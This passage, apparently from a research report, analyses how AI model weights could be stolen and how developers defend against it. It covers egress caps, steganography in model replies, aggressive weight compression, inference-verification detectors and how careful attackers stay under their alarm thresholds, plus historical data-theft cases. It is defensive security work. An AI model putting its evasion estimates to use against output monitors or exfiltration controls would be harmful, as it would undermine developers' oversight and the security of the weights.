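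Customers need their answers, so the cap can't be lower than the amount of text the service sends out. Greenblatt argued that this amount would be manageable for a developer's best model, because a company that expected extremely heavy use would do better to spend more on training. He gave the example of an imaginary GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people, and the developer could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. He gave a 25% chance that caps could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

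Models have turned out much smaller than in that example. Kimi K3, for instance, takes up 1.56 TB. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. A commenter on the post used public figures on Google's traffic and the size of xAI's models to estimate that one data centre's daily output and the size of a model are both between 1 and 10 TB. On either estimate, a cap on outgoing data that leaves room for customers would let a thief take the weights in about a day.

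That is a worst case, since a thief who used the entire connection would cut off every customer, which somebody would notice. But services need spare capacity for busy periods, and a thief could use some of it without disrupting anyone.

The cap also has to apply to all exits combined. If a developer limits each of 10,000 inference servers to 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them needs to send only 210 megabytes from each, which takes 28 minutes. Similarly, a cap at one of the cloud companies that host Claude doesn't limit traffic from the others.

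Caps also protect only large files. Developers often adapt a model with a LoRA, a small file of changes to the original weights. Rinberg estimates that a LoRA is 10 to 200 megabytes. He also estimates that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers receives 700 megabytes a day from AI models. Under a cap set at that level, a thief could take a LoRA in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

When Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, it gave the same reason as Greenblatt, that limits on outgoing traffic help the defender because the weights are so large. Its systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic also said that introducing the controls had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which had helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

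In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said these limits make theft of the weights "more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than its 2025 hope that they would make transfer very difficult. Neither document gives the cap, so an outsider can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months. OpenAI's list of approved destinations wouldn't by itself slow a thief who could send the weights to one of them.

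### Hiding the weights in ordinary replies

If the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, a thief can't simply send the file. One alternative is steganography, which means hiding data inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the model's replies. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown and three co-authors, January 2026) models such a theft. The attacker has already taken over an inference server and can read the decrypted weights, but has no physical access. It opens a large number of customer accounts and collects the hidden data through them. The number of days the theft takes is

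T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits before compression,
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression,
- E is the number of bits the service sends to an average account per day,
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses per day,
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

If the daily chance of detection is *p*, the chance of finishing a T-day transfer unnoticed is (1 − *p*) to the power T, as in the comparison of laboratories A and B.

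Brown and colleagues chose inputs to resemble a theft of GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so the weights total 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 TB. They also assumed that the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what they receive, and that the defenders have a 0.1% chance per day of noticing. If each account receives only text, at 10 pages or 240,000 bits a day, the hidden traffic is 4.8 billion bits a day, and moving the full model out takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressed to 1/32 of its size, the model takes 188 days.

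The table applies the formula to the paper's four types of use, each of which includes the ones above it.

| What an average account receives | Hidden data per day | Full size | Chance of success | 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| One image a day | 31 GB | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
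| 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

One image a day speeds up the theft more than compressing the weights 32-fold does. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that produce images and speech. The language model's servers would then need to send out only text, and the developer could cap their output accordingly.

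The thief's odds in this table are high mostly because it assumes a low detection rate. At 0.1% a day, a thief who stole data every day for a year would have a 69% chance of going unnoticed. Brown and colleagues call the rate "highly situational" and give no measurement for it, but they assume that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At 1% a day, the compressed text-only theft succeeds 15% of the time instead of 83%. The 3.7-day theft through images still succeeds 96% of the time at that rate, and 68% of the time at 10% a day.

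The assumption that *p* stays constant is even more questionable. In the model, an attacker who goes from 2,000 accounts to 200,000 finishes a hundred times sooner with no greater daily risk, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the number of accounts, doubling the accounts would halve the time but double the daily risk. When *p* is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *p* × T, which wouldn't change, so going faster wouldn't improve the attacker's odds. Compression would still help, since it shortens the theft without adding traffic. If the risk rose more steeply than that, the attacker would do better to go slowly and accept that the model would be older by the time the theft finished.

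The number of accounts is also a guess. Brown and colleagues start from 100 million daily users and assume the developer would easily spot an attacker who controlled more than 0.2% of them, or 200,000 accounts. Starting from total traffic gives a similar answer. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day. An attacker who received 0.2% of that and could use a tenth of it for hidden data would get 0.2 GB a day, a third of the figure in the table. So the text-only row seems about right for a very large covert operation, but a thief with 2,000 accounts would need 100 times as long.

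The hidden share of 0.1 is based on published work that hid about 5 bits in each word of text. Brown and colleagues use the same share for images, speech and video for simplicity, though they think it might be higher there. They also leave out the computation a thief would have to run on the developer's servers to compress the weights, which defenders might notice.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

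A developer's 4-bit copy has to run quickly enough to serve customers, but a thief only needs to rebuild a working model later and can spend time and money on repairs. Brown and colleagues tested how much further this lets a thief compress the weights. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared table, rebuilt the model from the table, and then trained it on ordinary text and instructions to recover lost ability.

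They tried this on two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 |
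| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11× | 48.5 |

As a control, models with random weights received the same repair training, and they scored 25.6 and 27.4. The compressed weights had therefore preserved the material, and the repair training hadn't taught it to the models.

The abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The MMLU results support something close to the lower figure on the smaller model, which lost 1.6 points at 14×. But that model's average loss (a measure of error) on ordinary web text rose noticeably, from 3.28 to 3.69. The larger model lost 5 points at 5× and 22 points at 11×. It also got much less repair training, 50 million tokens against the smaller model's 1 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and training. At 3.01 bits, an existing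 compression method called AQLM scored 65.6 on the 7-billion-parameter model, almost exactly the same as the new method, which had a large advantage only at lower precision.

The claim of 100× or more compression depends on Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Brown and colleagues found that they could compress its weights to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, with a very small average error in the weights. But they lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model. A small average error doesn't guarantee a working model, because a few unusual weights can matter a great deal.

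The paper includes no tests at frontier scale. The 1.05-trillion-parameter example is 150 times as large as the biggest model that Brown and colleagues compressed and then tested for ability. Larger models may well be easier to compress, as they suspect, because weight error fell with size in the models they measured. But thieves want frontier models for long, difficult tasks such as writing software, where small errors add up, and MMLU is a poor guide to how much of that ability would survive compression. The thief would also have to repair the compressed model without the developer's private training data.

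The theft model assumes 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per parameter, which is lower than any level in the MMLU results. Text-only theft looks harder at the levels that were measured. It takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time at 1.15 bits, 1,129 days and 32% at 3.01 bits, and 1,500 days and 22% at 4 bits, which needs no special method. These figures still assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection.

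### Compressing the replies

Defenders can also use compression, because the less data a service needs to send its customers, the lower the developer can set the cap. Greenblatt's scheme uses two data centres, an inner one that holds the valuable model and an outer one that serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that nobody would mind losing. The weaker model predicts each token of a reply, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave a 50% chance takes 1 bit to send, and a token to which it gave 99% takes about 0.014 bits. In a small experiment with Greenblatt, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, though reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures.

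*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several compression methods on larger models. On a set of a million real chats, Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, compressed replies to 18% of their original size. Adapting it to the topic of each conversation reduced that to 9%. When the large model first rewrote its answers to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could, the compressed answers came to 3 or 4%.

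Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model (Anthropic's Claude Haiku) drafts an answer and asks ten yes/no questions about it, the large model (Claude Opus) replies, and the small model revises its draft. The inner data centre can work out the questions for itself, so it has to send only the ten replies. These take up ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

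The next table shows what these reductions would mean if, as Rinberg assumes, the service sends 1 TB of text a day and the model is 1 TB. The figures are for a developer who sets the cap at exactly the volume of the compressed traffic and a thief who uses the whole cap.

| What the service sends out | Share of original size | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 100% | 1 day |
| Text compressed with a shared model | 18% | 6 days |
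| The same, adapted to the topic | 9% | 11 days |
| Short rewrites, compressed | 3.4–3.9% | 26–29 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 9 months to 4.5 years |

The last row isn't available in practice. On problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, the ten questions recovered between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. The large model often contributed little. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19% of the answers by answering its own questions, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. Customers paying for Opus would get something closer to Haiku. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

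Even the 9% method has an engineering problem, because both data centres have to compute exactly the same predictions, but AI chips often produce slightly different numbers on repeated runs. One small mismatch can make the rest of a reply unreadable.

The thief can also cancel out much of the defender's gain by compressing the weights. If the 1 TB model is an 8-bit copy and the thief manages to compress it to 1.15 bits per parameter, the level at which Qwen2-1.5B still worked well, the file shrinks to 144 GB. With traffic compressed to 9%, the cap is 90 GB a day, so the transfer takes 1.6 days instead of 11. A thief who could use only a tenth of the cap without anyone noticing would need 16 days. Compressing the replies is still worthwhile, since without it the same thief would need less than two days.

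### Checking the replies

A cap applies regardless of what the data contains. The simplest check on content is to flag replies that don't look like ordinary writing, such as long strings of numbers. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to measure how improbable each reply is. This would catch crude attempts, but a thief who hides data in fluent text could get past it.

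Inference verification is a stricter check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a seed, which is a number the service can record. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost the same text, so the developer can replay the prompt on a separate, trusted server and compare the results. If a compromised server changes its choice of tokens to carry hidden data, its output will differ from the trusted server's.

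Honest servers also disagree sometimes, because of the same small numerical differences that complicate text compression. The detector therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, so a careful thief can hide data within that tolerance. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculated how much could still get through, testing open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the share of information that a thief could extract to under 0.5%. By their estimate, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

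In Brown and colleagues' model of weight theft, the comparable quantity is *s*, the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. Reducing *s* from 0.1 to 0.005 would lengthen the theft of compressed weights through text alone from 188 days to 3,750 and cut its chance of success from 83% to about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure the hidden share differently. Neither the 2025 tests nor this calculation covers images or speech, which are the thief's fastest routes in the model.

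*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) is less reassuring about careful thieves. It presents a detector that adds up weak evidence over many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to about 1%, provided that normal traffic doesn't change. Combining evidence is necessary because, on the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch.

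The detector caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated traffic streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seed could keep its changes within the normal noise, and whether the detector caught it depended on the model. On Qwen3-32B, the detector always caught this attacker when the attacker hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the 2025 headline result, it never caught the attacker within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. The detector raised no false alarms on the honest streams.

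Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 detection rule, raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of the honest streams and missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 paper didn't specify how to combine evidence over time. Still, a security team couldn't use an alarm that goes off for nearly all normal traffic.

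Stealing a whole model at the undetected rates is slow. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day produces roughly 470 billion tokens, at 17 bits each. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controlled every server could take about 1.8 GB a day, so a 1 TB model would take around a year and a half. Compressed to 144 GB, it would take about 80 days, which is short enough to worry about. The same rate is enough to steal small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen replies, and it would unlock the weights if the thief had already obtained an encrypted copy another way.

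Verification also requires the trusted server to have its own copy of the weights, which gives the developer one more place to protect. The developer has to keep the seeds away from whoever controls the inference servers, or accept the weaker result. The check covers only the replies, so it won't catch weights that a compromised server sends over the internet in some other way.

### Marking and rearranging the weights

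Brown and colleagues also tested two changes to the weights themselves. Training one model to be harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%. The other change was an older idea, which Greenblatt had also recommended: regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

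Researchers who studied aggressive compression of model weights think their most promising defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer made that particular copy. Computing it for one layer takes a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA A100 chip. They could still read the full record after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Their compression alters weights far more than light training does and might damage the mark.

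A watermark shows which site or server a stolen copy came from. It doesn't stop or slow the theft, though it may deter an insider who fears being identified. To read the watermark, the developer has to get hold of the stolen weights. That is easy if a criminal publishes them, but may never be possible if a state runs the model on its own closed network.

### When the last step is easy

All of these estimates assume that the thief must send the file through an exit that the developer watches and limits. If the thief doesn't have to, the transfer may be the easiest part of the theft.

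The simplest case is a network with no cap on outbound traffic. At 10 Gbit/s, a modest speed for a data centre, 2.1 TB leaves in 28 minutes and a 4-bit copy in 7. Monitoring can still raise an alarm, but somebody has to act on it within minutes. A developer may also cap traffic from its inference servers but forget a backup system or research cluster that holds checkpoints.

If a developer keeps its weights with a cloud company, a thief may be able to copy them to another customer's account at the same company. The data then stays on the cloud company's network, which is fast enough that the file's size hardly matters, and need not pass through the developer's own exits, where the cap on outbound data applies. Anthropic's restrictions on cloud storage are meant to close this route, but a developer that relies only on a cap has no such protection.

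Insiders may not need to hide the transfer. Developers move weights legitimately, for example to the cloud platforms that serve their models, and someone has to be able to approve those transfers. A dishonest employee with that authority, or an intruder using the employee's account, could make a theft look like a routine copy to a new site. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer makes this harder, if that person checks the destination.

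A removable drive avoids the network. Karvonen points out that weights can leave a data centre only through its internet connection or physically, "such as a hard drive going out the front door". A 2.1 TB file fits on a pocket-sized portable drive, and reading it from fast storage may take less than an hour. Greenblatt's physical precautions for a site with strict caps include a single entrance, searches and scans of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. He still counted it as a big win if a cap forced thieves to smuggle drives or drill through walls.

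## What do real large thefts show about the last step?

Thieves have taken very large amounts of data from companies and governments, and the published accounts of these thefts are the main evidence about the last step that doesn't come from a model or an exercise. Investigators reconstructed some of the reported volumes from traces on the victims' machines, but others are claims by criminals trying to sell the data.

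### Spies on the network

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, describes break-ins at 141 organisations by a group Mandiant believed to be a unit of the Chinese army. China's defence ministry rejected such accusations as groundless. Mandiant observed the group take 6.5 TB of compressed data from one organisation over ten months.

The group's usual method was fairly simple:

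1. An employee opened a malicious file sent by email, which installed a backdoor, a program for controlling the computer from outside. The backdoor contacted the group's servers itself, because firewalls are better at blocking connections that start outside the network than connections that start inside.
2. The intruders packed the files they wanted into password-protected archives. One script that Mandiant recovered cut the archives into pieces of 200 megabytes.
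3. They sent the archives out through the backdoor or by ordinary file transfer. Some of the backdoors disguised their traffic as chat messages or calendar updates.
4. They deleted the archives, so that little evidence of the theft remained.

Spread over ten months, 6.5 TB is about 21 GB a day, or 2 Mbit/s. At that rate, copying the weights of the 1.05-trillion-parameter example would take 98 days at 16 bits per parameter and 25 days at 4 bits.

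Stealing weights would be harder than stealing documents in two respects. Documents are useful one at a time, and in one case an intruder came back every week for four weeks just to take the past week's email, whereas a thief who loses access halfway through copying a model has almost nothing. Ordinary archiving software also shrinks emails and reports much more than it shrinks weights.

The 6.5 TB is probably an underestimate of what this group could take. Mandiant often couldn't measure thefts, for reasons including the deleted archives, the long delay before an investigation began, and victims who cared more about restoring their systems than finding out what they had lost. It also found that its clients' existing monitoring "rarely records or identifies the data theft".

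A theft from South Korea's courts took longer and moved less data. According to Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers* (2024), investigators blamed the North Korean group Lazarus and found that the intruders had sent 1,014 GB out of the court network through eight servers, four of them in South Korea. The intruders were inside by 7 January 2021, and probably earlier, and the outgoing data did not give them away. They stayed until antivirus software detected their malware on 9 February 2023, which an official attributed to an update of the software.

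Police didn't start investigating until December 2023, after the media had reported the breach. By then seven of the eight servers had no usable records left. Police recovered 4.7 GB of stolen files from the eighth, about 0.5% of the total. The total volume is known fairly precisely, but nobody knows what most of the data was.

### Insiders with access

In spring 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates the loss at between 180 GB and 34 TB. The range is so wide because the CIA did not monitor user activity on the network that held the tools. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

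The thief most likely carried the data out on removable media, since the CIA's investigators found no effective controls on such devices. Staff also shared administrator passwords. Even so, the network met all the agency's security requirements at the time.

One detail in the CIA's findings weakly supports the idea that size protects data. The final versions of the tools were in a folder of several terabytes called Gold, and the investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it. They gave three reasons: Gold was better protected, WikiLeaks had published material from elsewhere when newer and more usable versions were in Gold, and the folder's size "made it harder to export". But the investigators inferred that the folder was safe without observing a failed attempt to copy it, and nobody can separate the effect of its size from that of its better protection.

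Size was no great obstacle to Harold Martin, a contractor at several US government agencies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 press release *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge*, he admitted taking secret material from the late 1990s until August 2016, which he kept in his house and car. eWeek's *NSA Contractor Committed ‘Breathtaking’ Thefts, DOJ Alleges* (2016) quotes a court filing that puts the contents of the computers and storage devices seized from him at "conservatively, fifty terabytes". That total covers everything on the devices, so the stolen part was probably smaller. Fifty terabytes would hold 23 copies of the example model at 16 bits.

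Outsiders seem to have uncovered this theft too. CyberScoop's *Ex-NSA contractor pleads guilty to vast classified data leak* cites a Politico report that researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had alerted the National Security Agency to Martin.

### Criminals with something to sell

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, the chip designer. Nvidia told SecurityWeek that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information, but didn't confirm how much data they took. The figure of about 1 TB comes from the group. *Nvidia breached by attackers who seem shocked by hack back* (Dissent, 2022) reproduces messages in which Lapsus$ called the haul "almost 1tb" and asked Nvidia for a fee not to publish it.

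SecurityWeek dates the intrusion to 23 February, and Lapsus$ wrote that message on the 26th. If the intruders moved the whole terabyte in those three days, they averaged about 30 Mbit/s, roughly 15 times the pace of the theft that Mandiant observed. They may well have been inside longer, in which case the average was lower.

Lapsus$ was very different from a state agency. ISPreview's *UK Court Convicts Lapsus$ Hacker for Breaching ISP BT and EE* (2023) reports that a London jury found Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old, responsible for the Nvidia hack and several others. Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jury didn't rule on criminal intent.

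The largest claimed theft on record is also the least certain. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina began advertising data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a Chinese state facility that runs simulations for more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN) reported that the seller claimed to have extracted more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) over about six months. CNN couldn't verify the claim, although several experts who looked at samples thought they were genuine.

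The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the 10 petabytes claimed. The security blog NetAskari, in *China's massive data leak of military secrets?*, judged them real but doubted that anyone could take that much unnoticed without help from an insider. NetAskari later spoke to someone who claimed to be the hacker. This person described getting in through a compromised VPN server (VPNs give staff remote access to a network) and pulling the data out through a botnet, a large set of machines under the hacker's control. After seeing a screenshot of the storage, NetAskari called the story closer to real than fake in *NSCC hack*, but admitted that the screenshot proved little. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that other researchers are more sceptical.

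Taking ten petabytes in six months requires an average of about 5 Gbit/s, so the doubts about the volume are reasonable. But even if the seller exaggerated the volume a thousandfold, the theft would still be 10 TB, nearly five times the size of the example model. A supercomputing centre resembles an AI developer's cluster more than the other victims do, because it holds huge files and regularly sends large results to outside users. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that spreading the download across many servers would have made an alert less likely, because small flows are less noticeable than one large one.

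### Leaks of model weights

Known leaks of weights involve much smaller files. In October 2022 somebody published image-generating models belonging to NovelAI, a service run by the American company Anlatan. A copyright notice quoted in an online discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, describes the files as leaked checkpoints. NovelAI said at the time that an intruder had got into its code repositories. Its image models were based on Stable Diffusion, an open model with about a billion parameters, so each would take up only 2 to 4 GB at 16 or 32 bits, which could be sent over a home connection in an evening.

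The leak of Meta's LLaMA in early 2023 didn't require a break-in. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers, and soon after it began taking applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to download the whole set. The set had four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, totaling 236 GB at 16 bits. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

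Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way in January 2024, when a 70-billion-parameter model appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it and that the copy had a watermark. The largest version was roughly 44 GB, at about 5 bits per parameter.

In the LLaMA and Mistral cases, the developer had sent the weights to outside parties, so no one had to steal them from its network. Neither leak is evidence about whether a thief could get a closed model out of a production cluster. They do show that weights can leak through partners, a route that a flag planted in the developer's own storage would not test.

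Accidental publication is another route that an egress limit would not catch. In 2026 Anthropic leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code through human error, and users copied it more than 8,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub despite mass takedowns, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*. The leak included no weights. The size of a weight file makes it harder to publish by accident and to copy, but LLaMA's weights still spread widely.

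### The cases side by side

| Case | Volume | Duration | Route | What exposed it | Basis for the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation in Mandiant's report | 6.5 TB, compressed | 10 months | Network | Mandiant's investigation | Observed; probably a minimum |
| South Korean courts, 2021–23 | 1.01 TB | At least 25 months | Network, through eight servers | Antivirus software that found the malware | Police total; 0.5% of the files identified |
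| CIA, 2016 | 180 GB to 34 TB | Unknown | Probably removable media | WikiLeaks' announcement | The CIA's own estimate |
| Harold Martin, until 2016 | 50 TB on his devices | About 20 years | Carried home | Reportedly a tip from Kaspersky | Court filing; includes everything on the devices |
| Nvidia, 2022 | About 1 TB | Possibly three days | Network | Nvidia found the intrusion | The thieves' claim |
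| Tianjin, 2026 | 10,000 TB | About six months | Network, through a botnet | The seller's advertisement | The seller's claim; a few GB seen |
| NovelAI, 2022 | 2 to 4 GB per model | Unknown | Break-in to code repositories | Files appeared online | Arithmetic from the model's design |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 236 GB | Not applicable | Shared with researchers, then posted | Files appeared online | Arithmetic from the parameter counts |
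| Mistral, 2024 | About 44 GB | Not applicable | A customer's employee | Files appeared online | Arithmetic from the parameter count |

Four of the thefts have both a volume and a duration, so their average pace can be applied to the example model.

| Theft | Average pace | Example model at 16 bits (2.1 TB) | At 4 bits (0.53 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean courts | 1.3 GB a day | 4.3 years | 13 months |
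| Organisation in Mandiant's report | 21 GB a day | 98 days | 25 days |
| Nvidia, if the claim and dates are right | 333 GB a day | 6 days | 38 hours |
| Tianjin, if the claim is right | 55 TB a day | 55 minutes | 14 minutes |

These are averages, and the thieves probably sent data in bursts. The pace of the court theft may have depended more on how often the intruders found something worth taking than on how fast they could send data.

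### What the victims had at the exit

Thieves have taken terabytes from protected networks, but most of the protection was probably meant to keep intruders out. The clearest example is the CIA network, which had neither activity monitoring nor effective controls on removable media. Mandiant's remark about its clients' monitoring suggests that many companies around 2010 also focused on keeping intruders out, at least when it came to network traffic. No egress limit appears in the accounts of these thefts, so they can't show how well such a limit works against a determined thief.

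Real thefts give some idea of what a limit on outbound data would have to catch. The theft that Mandiant observed averaged about 2 Mbit/s, which is very little for a company with thousands of employees. A cap low enough to stop it would also have stopped the company's ordinary work. An AI developer's cap would miss it too if the cap left room for customer traffic, because 2 Mbit/s comes to about 21 GB a day, only about 2% of the 1 TB of text that Rinberg estimates OpenAI sends out daily. A storage cluster that holds checkpoints but serves no customers could have a much tighter cap.

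A list of approved destinations, which OpenAI has described using in its research environment, would probably have done more against these thieves. The group Mandiant described received stolen data on its own servers and on hijacked machines around the world, which is why Mandiant warned that blocking Chinese addresses doesn't work. If the victims had blocked every address except a short list of approved ones, the group would have had to take over one of the approved destinations first. The same goes for the eight servers in the South Korean case. Such a list is hard to use at an ordinary company, where employees need to reach the whole internet, but machines that only store weights need to connect to few others.

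Weights are also easier to watch than documents. The group Mandiant described stole blueprints, contracts and emails, which employees open all day, so each theft looked like normal work until the data left. A developer knows exactly which files hold its weights and roughly which programs should read them. That advantage is smaller on inference servers, where the weights are always in use.

### Thefts that nobody hears about

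The record of large thefts includes only those that were discovered. The CIA's investigators wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". WikiLeaks exposed the CIA theft by publishing stolen data, and FlamingChina and Lapsus$ exposed theirs by asking for money. A state that steals a model to use it has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the most worrying kind of weight theft is also the least likely to appear in the record.

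Victims also keep breaches quiet. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied Lapsus$, described "chronic underreporting" of such incidents, according to the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. The South Korean courts handled their breach internally for almost ten months before the press reported it.

But the record also leaves out the thefts that failed, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. A company that blocks a suspicious upload rarely announces it, and may never learn what the upload contained. Suppose thieves try to send out a large file ten times and succeed every time, or try 100 times and defenders block 90 attempts without telling anyone. Both cases produce ten thefts. If five of the ten become public, an outsider sees the same record in both cases, though the success rate is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

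The reported volumes are also biased. Investigators tend to undercount because logs expire and thieves delete traces, while sellers have a motive to overcount. The figures for the two fastest thefts in the table of speeds, Tianjin and Nvidia, come from the thieves. The argument that a thief can move a frontier model out within a week therefore relies on the weakest evidence in the set.

### Where the thieves were caught

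None of the six large thefts shows any sign that defenders caught the thief entering or cut off the transfer partway through. The South Korean antivirus software found the intruders after they had been inside for over two years. Nvidia found its intruders too late to prevent the theft. WikiLeaks and a seller revealed two of the other thefts, and a tip reportedly led to Martin.

Authorised attacks from the same years only partly fit this pattern. One of the two organisations that CISA attacked reported no reaction to a gigabyte of outgoing data. At the other, the first upload failed, probably because a defence stopped the data from leaving. That failure is public only because CISA publishes its exercises.

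Intruders stayed inside for an average of 356 days at the victims where Mandiant could measure it, which gave them many chances to send files out. At ordinary organisations like these, a captured flag may be a fairly good sign that a thief could also get the data out.

A flag would have been of little use against the insiders. On the CIA's network, testers who started with an employee's login and the shared passwords could probably have captured almost any flag within a day, but this would have shown only that staff could read the files. Testers who started from outside might have failed, which would have falsely suggested that the files were safe. The thief probably took advantage of the lack of control over removable drives, and finding that gap would have required someone to try to leave the building with a copy.

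Acting after the data has left seems to achieve little. Lapsus$ claimed that Nvidia had retaliated by breaking into one of the group's machines and encrypting the drives that held the stolen files, but the group said it had a backup. Nvidia hadn't confirmed the break-in when Dissent reported the claim.

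## How could a test measure the last step without risking the weights?

Red teams outside AI already send harmless data out of the networks they attack, to see whether anyone stops it. AI developers could do the same with a harmless file the size of a model's weights, but neither they nor outside evaluators appear to have published such a test on a production network.

### Precedents

CISA's 2022 exercise is the closest public example. For each of the red team's 13 conspicuous actions, CISA lists the tools that should have detected it, what the staff should have done next, and what they reported doing. The plan allowed the team to send out a gigabyte of mock data as web traffic, as a file transfer, or inside DNS or ICMP traffic, which networks use to look up addresses and report errors, respectively. The staff reported no reaction to that transfer, but when the team began listing the network's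 accounts, the staff isolated the machine the team was using. Antivirus software also removed a known malicious file, and four employees reported a fake ransomware attack.

This organisation ran regular penetration tests, and the red team found nothing easy to exploit on more than three million internet addresses. But most of its servers could send traffic anywhere on the internet. A developer whose tests all end at a flag could have the same weakness without knowing it.

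For CISA's test to be very informative about weight theft, it would need a larger transfer and a record of how quickly staff reacted. A gigabyte takes eight seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s, which leaves defenders no time to respond. CISA recorded only whether staff reacted to the transfer, so a slow reaction and a fast one would have looked much the same in its table.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had already asked for more detailed measurements. Its *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) told testers to record how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion, what alerted them, and how long they took to contain it. The defenders had to be representative of the real ones, and the network had to carry the traffic expected on a real mission.

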